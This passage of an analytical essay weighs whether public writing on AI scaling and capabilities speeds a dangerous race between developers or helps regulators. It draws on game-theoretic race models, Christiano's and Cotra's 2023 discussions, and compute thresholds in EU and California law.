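where m is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how surely the team with the higher score wins. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 10.

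Decisiveness (m) matters because it determines how much a team gains by lowering its safety. Suppose two equally capable teams have full enmity, know each other's capability, and choose the same safety level s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth s to it, so it gains smε/4. It also loses ε/2, because half the time it would have won anyway and now runs a greater risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = 2/m. Up to m = 2, both teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 50% at m = 4 and 80% at m = 10.

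Solving the same model for unequal teams, again with public capabilities and full enmity, gives these risks:

| Decisiveness | Rivals 0.2 apart | Rivals 0.9 apart |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0% | 0% |
| m = 4 | 48% | 19% |
| m = 10 | 76% | 27% |
| Higher score always wins | 80% | 10% |

The last column falls at the end because the weaker team, which takes few precautions, can no longer win by luck.

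Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared public with private capabilities. In their main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is the most dangerous only above m = 6. Below that, private information is the most dangerous, so revealing capabilities makes the race safer. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concluded that "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". A race in which competitors don't know even their own capabilities is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

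The threshold of 6 is specific to those settings, and public information is not always much worse above it. At the extreme where the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of just under 50% in both cases. With µ = 3 and full enmity, public information doubles the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. They illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik. The Americans could see that they were only slightly behind, and they launched a satellite of their own within four months.

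### When the loser can cause a disaster too

Both models assume that only the winner's precautions matter. But a company in second place may also train and test dangerous systems, so Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's.

The risk rises as the loser's share grows, whatever the teams know about each other. Precautions still slow each team down, but the team gets less of the benefit, so it takes fewer of them. If the two equally capable teams at m = 4 have equal weight, each halves its safety from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. When enmity is below its maximum, a smaller effect lowers the risk, because a weak team that expects to lose now has a reason to be careful.

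### Rivals who watch each other

In both models the teams choose their precautions once and never get to react. Real companies can slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Each firm may hold back because it knows that if it sped up, its rival would too. This threat weakens if firms can hide their progress. Suppose that a firm's progress stays secret for six months and that safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed. A firm that cheats can then build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Firms that reveal their unreleased models' abilities can therefore keep holding back in more situations, and disclosures like OpenAI's loss curve may help.

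The effect of openness is less simple when firms do not fully trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes firms that would each like to stop if the other did too, but suspect that the other may be a fanatic who never will. When trust is moderate, slightly better monitoring can make the race more dangerous, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Much faster monitoring solves this, because a firm that stops first then loses very little.

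### Knowing a rival's position and knowing a method

All these results about information concern how capable a rival is or how fast it is moving. Most writing about scaling laws instead conveys a method and a belief about what more compute will achieve. A reader of the Chinchilla paper, or of an essay about it, learns how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, but not how far DeepMind has progressed since. Bostrom draws much the same distinction between openness about science and code, which brings competitors closer together, and openness about capabilities, which mainly helps outsiders prepare.

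The finding that public information raises risk therefore has little bearing on an essay about scaling. It applies better to METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss curve, because that analysis describes one company's progress. Even then, the effect on risk depends on how decisive the race is and whether the companies can respond to what they learn.

The danger of a smaller lead also applies here, because a method can make the weaker team more capable. In the table for unequal teams, reducing the gap from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the risk from 19% to 48% at m = 4, but has no effect at m = 1, where luck matters so much that nobody gains by cutting corners. The increase also depends on how much of the lead disappears. Suppose a lead of 0.5 represents seven months, the higher score always wins, and commentary saves the follower nine days, as in the earlier illustration based on GPT-3. The lead then falls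 to about 0.48, and the risk rises from 50% to 52%. One essay among many would contribute a tiny fraction of that increase.

A persuasive essay would mainly affect who enters the race and how much they spend, and the models are less helpful on both. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the number of competitors and their budgets as given, and suggest that future work should let states stay out of the race. In the 2013 model, a third team raises the risk from 30% to 40% when capabilities are public, but the third team in that model is as likely as the others to be the strongest. A company that needed an outsider to convince it would probably start well behind. If it stays behind the top two, it doesn't change the leader's precautions, and it adds to the danger only if a losing team can also cause a disaster.

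*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Firms put a larger share into speed when they have more competitors. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that more money can make the outcome safer when there are few competitors, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. On this model, an essay that persuades a new company to enter is more worrying than one that persuades an existing competitor to spend more.

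The belief that scaling works may be the most dangerous thing an essay can spread. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to their no-information case, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Scaling laws supply part of this knowledge. In the two-team example, the risk rises from zero to 15% when each team learns its own strength but nothing about the other's.

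Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race highly decisive when developers can see clearly how more research will turn into success. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending on the bomb rose to 0.4% of GDP by 1944. The United States went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Developers act on how decisive they believe the race is, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can also raise the risk.

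However, scaling laws could make a race safer, provided that precautions take little compute or time. If success depends mostly on who has the most chips, a company gains little by skimping on safety, which corresponds to a high µ. Doubling µ from 3 to 6 cuts the risk in a two-team race with public capabilities from 30% to 16%. Scaling laws probably don't make a race safer if safety means leaving a finished model unused for six months.

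Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that complete openness would slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, while labs that shared everything would take 69 months. Gan notes that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. Commentary on old scaling laws is even further from complete openness, because it gives followers what the leader already knows while the leader keeps its newer findings private. This helps the followers catch up a little, but every lab still has a reason to race.

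## Lost time weighed against public understanding

When outside analysis helps a slower developer move faster, safety researchers and governments have less time to prepare. But officials can read the same analysis, and they may learn more from it than the developer does. Publishing it could therefore be worthwhile even if it speeds up development.

Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, tried to estimate both sides of this tradeoff. He ran the Alignment Research Center and wanted its testing team, ARC Evals (later METR), to publish more of what it learned about language models. This meant the tests, the results, accounts of what the models did well or badly, and even small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He had helped start the team, but said he did so because he already thought the benefits of such work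 were large.

### Half a day returned

Christiano accepted that this information would attract investment and speed AI up. He expected later progress to be slower because people would already have made the easy improvements. His main example was *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task in a series of steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, cheap improvements would go unmade until interest rose, and then somebody would make them all at once. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable.

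He also thought that time would become more valuable, because as AI grew more dangerous, more people would work on the risks and they could study systems closer to the ones they feared. He guessed that for technical work, a day with very powerful AI would be worth about two present days. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times.

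If c is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day in present days, then speeding AI up by one day has a net value of

c × v − 1

in present days. The table adds some values of c and v that Christiano did not propose.

| Days given back, c | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
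| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Under his central guesses, the loss and the gain cancel exactly. If a later day is worth two earlier ones, the result ranges from a loss of one day, when none of the lost time is recovered (c = 0), to a gain of 0.8 days when c is 0.9. If every value of c in that range is equally likely, the average is a loss of 0.1 days. Whether the result is a gain or a loss therefore depends on c and on how much a later day is worth, and nobody has measured either.

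Christiano thought the world would have been safer if people had built GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a much larger number of slower computers, because they would then have had little room to spend more. But by 2023, he thought further acceleration was harmful on balance, though less harmful than many people feared.

He argued for publishing mainly because it would improve understanding. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments respond to what they believe AI can do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the speed-up. If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, for example, the speed-up would add back only 2 to 4%.

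He gave several reasons for expecting little time to be lost. Enthusiasts were already pushing hard enough to run short of chips, money and trained researchers, so each extra enthusiast added less than the one before. People who worked with the models knew their abilities well, so published results mostly informed everybody else. Withholding a clever technique also gained little time, since users had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

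### From agents to scaling laws

Christiano was writing about tests of what models can do, and some of his argument doesn't hold for writing about scaling, which encourages people to build larger models. He liked agents partly because a person can follow their steps, and he thought relying on them was safer than relying on larger models with the same level of ability.

Oliver Habryka (habryka on LessWrong) also doubted the claim about agents. In a comment on the post, he predicted that developers would train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, which would make them hard to check. Both men were partly right. OpenAI and DeepSeek did use large-scale reinforcement learning to build o1 and R1, but both models reason in written steps.

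The clawback is also less favourable for scaling. Christiano noted in a footnote that c must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the outcome exactly a day closer. It is above zero for fields with little investment and below zero for fields with a lot. He thought c was above zero for software and spending on machine learning, but "well below 0" for more and better chips.

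An essay that persuades a company to scale up affects both. If the company buys chips that already exist, it gets a quick boost, but the next one has to wait until chipmakers produce more, and that delay gives some time back. Its orders also pay for new factories and better chips, which speed up everything that follows. If c were −0.5, each day gained now would mean losing the equivalent of two present days. Christiano gave no figure for this case, so his break-even result doesn't automatically apply to an essay on scaling.

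His point about enthusiasm carries over better, but only from about 2022, when the big labs no longer needed convincing.

A minister can understand a test in which a model breaks into a computer, while a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 means nothing to most people. But the test measures a model that already exists, and a trend in compute gives some warning about models nobody has trained yet.

One reader of Christiano's post wrote instead, in a short review on the same page, that techniques for training the underlying models are bad to share, while tests and their results are good to share. By that standard, an explanation of Chinchilla is bad to share and a chart of compute over time is probably good. The distinction matters more for new findings than for published ones like Chinchilla.

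### Three years later

If early investment makes later growth harder, growth in training compute should slow after a boom. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025), written for California's legislators, includes a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much compute by 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. That is growth of about 4.6-fold a year until 2026 and about 3.2-fold a year from 2026 to 2030. This is the kind of slowdown Christiano had in mind, but it is mild and most of it is still to come.

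So far there is little sign that faster progress early on has led to slower progress later. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put growth in training compute at four- to five-fold a year from 2018 to 2024 and found that larger numbers of chips had become its main source. OpenAI's loss then fell faster in 2026 than before, although part of that may have been the company catching up. This doesn't refute Christiano, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have moved in 2026 if companies had spent less in 2023. But it is evidence against the view that the boom would use up the easy gains within three years.

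Governments have both introduced and withdrawn rules on AI. About three months after Christiano's post, President Biden signed an order that required developers to report on very large models. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the order contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

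California's Governor Newsom vetoed a strict AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a much lighter one, SB 53, a year later, although AI had become a good deal more capable in between. As the committee noted, SB 53's supporters dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was going through the legislature. More capable AI did not reliably lead to stronger rules, which is a reason to doubt that the value of a day for policy keeps doubling.

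### Thirty answers to a survey

In late summer 2023, Ajeya Cotra asked other people in the field a similar question. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and planned to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought it was worthwhile anyway.

She was worried about the *unilateralist's curse*. If many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will take it, even if most of the others correctly think it's a mistake. So she asked 47 people whether the funding would do more good than harm, leaving aside better uses for the money, and 30 replied.

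| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, the majority among those she asked would still have been 25 of 47, or 53%. But the respondents were less comfortable than they appear in the table, since 11 of the 30 said their first reaction was to feel torn.

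Cotra chose the 47 people herself. She looked for fairly senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI, and who she thought would have their own views. She tried to include academics, policy researchers, lab employees and people close to the most pessimistic groups. The result is therefore informative about specialists who already feared AI, but not about what officials or the public would have said, and very little about experts who think the danger is exaggerated. Her invitation also gave her opinion and reasons, which may have swayed some people. Her husband, Christiano, was among the respondents, although ARC Evals could not apply for the money.

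The question was about benchmarks and similar measurements. A person could support those and still object to an essay urging companies to build larger models. Jonathan Uesato, one of the strongest supporters, was even more confident about tests for dangerous abilities, because they are less closely tied to improving AI in general. By that reasoning, he should be less confident about essays on scaling.

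### The case for keeping quiet

Nate Soares, a leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Cotra in reply that he had no idea whether the funding would help. He agreed that people probably need to be able to see what AI can do. But he said tests might miss the real problems and make everyone feel safer than they should, and he did not think anybody had a workable plan for what to do if they learned that AI had become dangerous. He expected developers either to continue into disaster or to realise how serious the danger was and slow down drastically. He would rather have seen people working on hard limits straight away.

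Christiano's estimate depends on whether anyone can act on the knowledge, because otherwise it has no benefit to set against the lost time. Suppose his benefit-to-harm ratio of between 5 and 10 assumes that somebody will use the knowledge well. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the ratio falls to between 0.5 and 1, and publishing at best breaks even. On this assumption, publishing is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10 to 20%.

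The best reply to Soares comes from his own institute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek used for R1. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Nobody could have set these limits sensibly without knowing how much compute current models use. The treaty may not be workable, since governments would have to agree to stop the production of models that companies already sell.

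Habryka told Cotra that he was confident slowing AI down was good. He was not persuaded that humanity is better placed to handle superhuman AI now than it would be later. On this view, a lost day is a real loss, and the prospect of getting half of it back, as Christiano suggests, is a poor justification for losing it. If Christiano allowed for that recovery by counting only a quarter of the delay as harm, removing the allowance would multiply the harm by four and cut his ratio of benefit to harm from between 5 and 10 to between 1.25 and 2.5. The benefits would still be larger, but the ratio is a wild guess, and if it were too high by a factor of three, the harm would be larger instead.

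Habryka leaned towards funding the measurements. He thought small experiments costing less than $1 million were probably good, and that spending $5 million to train advanced models on many game environments would be bad. He was more confident that people should talk openly about the danger of extinction. So he wanted AI to slow down but did not think everybody should stop discussing what it could do.

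Tamsin Leake, who works on alignment, went much further and asked people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI altogether. She argued that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, so almost any finding helps the people building it more. She added that safety research has more steps that must be done in sequence, which extra staff cannot speed up.

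She argued that being public is a matter of degree, because hardly anybody pays attention to exactly the ideas that would help them most. Nobody should therefore help an idea go from 85% public to 87% on the grounds that it is already out. She also rejected the defence that one writer's influence is tiny, since the total risk is made up of many small contributions and each one should push in the right direction. She added that labelling ideas as dangerous only helps readers find the powerful ones.

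Leake is right that "already published" does not mean "fully noticed". Baidu's curves were public for years before they affected anybody's plans. But an article that informs both a hesitant company and a hesitant government has opposing effects, so a writer has to compare their sizes. Leake partly accepted this in the discussion that followed, where she said she wanted people to weigh the consequences before publishing and thought they overestimated the benefits.

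One reply used Leake's own numbers to argue against her. Suppose that ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on safety, and that they are equally good. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities work, AI would advance less than 10% faster. If they instead stayed in safety but stopped publishing, and this halved their progress, secrecy would slow safety research far more than it slowed capabilities. Leake's supporters answered with the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped to develop and that OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into a popular product. If a few safety findings are that valuable to companies, the number of safety researchers is a poor guide to how much their work speeds up AI.

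Other people in the discussion pointed out that an idea alone seldom changes what a lab does, because labs already have too many ideas and wait for experimental evidence. This is a good defence of essays that speculate about methods, but a weaker one for essays on scaling, which could cite experiments that OpenAI and DeepMind had already paid for.

Avoiding public discussion can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Another commenter on Christiano's post said that many people who worried about AI were surprised when simple agents arrived in 2023, while researchers trying to improve AI had been discussing such agents openly.

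### A number for lawmakers

All of these benefits are hard to measure, but one is written into law through *compute thresholds*, rules that apply to a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of compute to train it. Comparing the main thresholds with the compute used to train GPT-3 makes their size easier to picture.

| Rule | Line, in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3's compute | What happens above it |
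|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 3 | Training is banned |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 32 | The developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model, reduces serious risks and reports incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 320 | The developer publishes a report on the model and reports serious incidents |

In California, developers with revenues above $500 million must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks, though the law sets no standard for those procedures. In Europe, a model above the threshold counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold the same way.

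These laws depend on the link between compute and ability that the scaling papers established. California's committee gave this reason for defining the most advanced models by compute, saying that progress "owes mostly to 'scaling'". Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

Legislators therefore got a concept from the public analysis of scaling, but it is much less clear that they got the numbers from it. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported that the 10²⁵ threshold was in a compromise text that leaked during the final negotiations in December 2023. At a press conference soon afterwards, the Commission said it had chosen the threshold to include important generative models. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers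 determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, the Commission left companies to work out whether their own models exceeded it. Neither account mentions a dataset.

Jaime Sevilla, who had defended Epoch's data on training compute in 2022, co-wrote the study for the Commission's research centre with three others. He was well placed to know whether Epoch's figures had determined the European line, yet Erben and colleagues wrote only that the negotiators had "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models of the time.

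Negotiators could have picked a round-number threshold using only the labs' own papers. Google's PaLM, the largest model whose training compute a leading lab had described in full, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁵ was about four times higher. But the papers could not show whether any existing model had crossed it. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret, and only the outside estimate of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP put it above the threshold. Any negotiator who checked which models the law would cover needed that estimate or private information from OpenAI.

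The American figure has even less history behind it. Biden's order used 10²⁶, then SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same number. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number in Biden's order "arbitrary". Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), thought the European threshold probably covered several existing models and the American one probably covered none. The American threshold may have been set higher so that it would apply only to the next generation of models.

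*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, relies on Heim and Koessler's work but does not list Epoch's dataset among its references. It advises against using compute alone, because better methods keep reducing the amount a model needs and because compute reveals little about how people will use the model. If lawmakers use compute at all, the report recommends using it as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

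Some readers still need a plain account of training compute, and no AI company would learn anything from it. Even specialists advising a legislature can confuse a total with a speed. The California committee's analysis describes SB 1047's threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, when the threshold is a total number of operations. Reaching that speed would take about 320 billion of the chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and OpenAI had 25,000. The text of SB 53 has the unit right.

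### Keeping the number up to date

Outside data became more useful once the laws existed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Epoch for its estimate that a model at the European threshold costs tens of millions of euros to train. That gave companies a rough idea of who would have to comply. Jack Clark of Anthropic had already done a similar calculation in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He predicted that the European rule would cover far more companies than its drafters expected, and guessed that the French company Mistral was already covered.

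He seems to have been right about the trend. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used Epoch's data to count the public models above each threshold and project those counts to the end of 2028.

| Line, in FLOP | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Erben and colleagues thought regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommended raising the European compute threshold to 10²⁶. But if compute grows four- to five-fold a year, it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months, and by the end of 2028 the higher threshold would cover at least four times as many models as they wanted. They therefore suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. The second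 option works only if somebody keeps track of the largest runs.

More efficient methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the regulatory compute threshold. A regulator has to decide whether the threshold should track the leading developers or catch every model above a certain level of danger, and data alone cannot settle that choice.

The study also found a direct use for scaling laws in enforcement. A regulator can compare a model's performance with what scaling laws predict for the compute its developer declared. If the model performs much better than predicted, the developer may have left some compute out of the declaration. It may also have found a better method, so the gap is a reason to investigate and not proof of cheating.

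The Commission did listen to some of this advice. Its research centre ran a panel of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and JRC (2025) reports that their work informed the official guidelines on which developers the rules cover. But the threshold stayed at 10²⁵. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had still not promised to change it although experts and several governments had asked. Soares's doubt applies here in a modest form, because nobody had acted on the knowledge even though it was public and an official study had turned it into a recommendation.

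Regulators can also get information without relying on public estimates. Since August 2025, companies above the European threshold have had to report to the Commission, which can learn their figures without revealing them to competitors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours that approach for sensitive commercial information. It also makes the argument about published secrets, advising that what competitors already know can be made public with little or no harm.

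A legislator drafting the first such law, or a journalist checking whether a company has reported honestly, needs public figures rather than private reports, though not always figures for each model. When a reader of Christiano's post worried that labs would compete for the best test results, an ARC Evals employee replied that the team had published only how many agents completed each task. Similarly, someone deciding where to set a threshold often needs only the number of models above it. A rival would learn much less from that number than from an estimate of what it took to train GPT-4.
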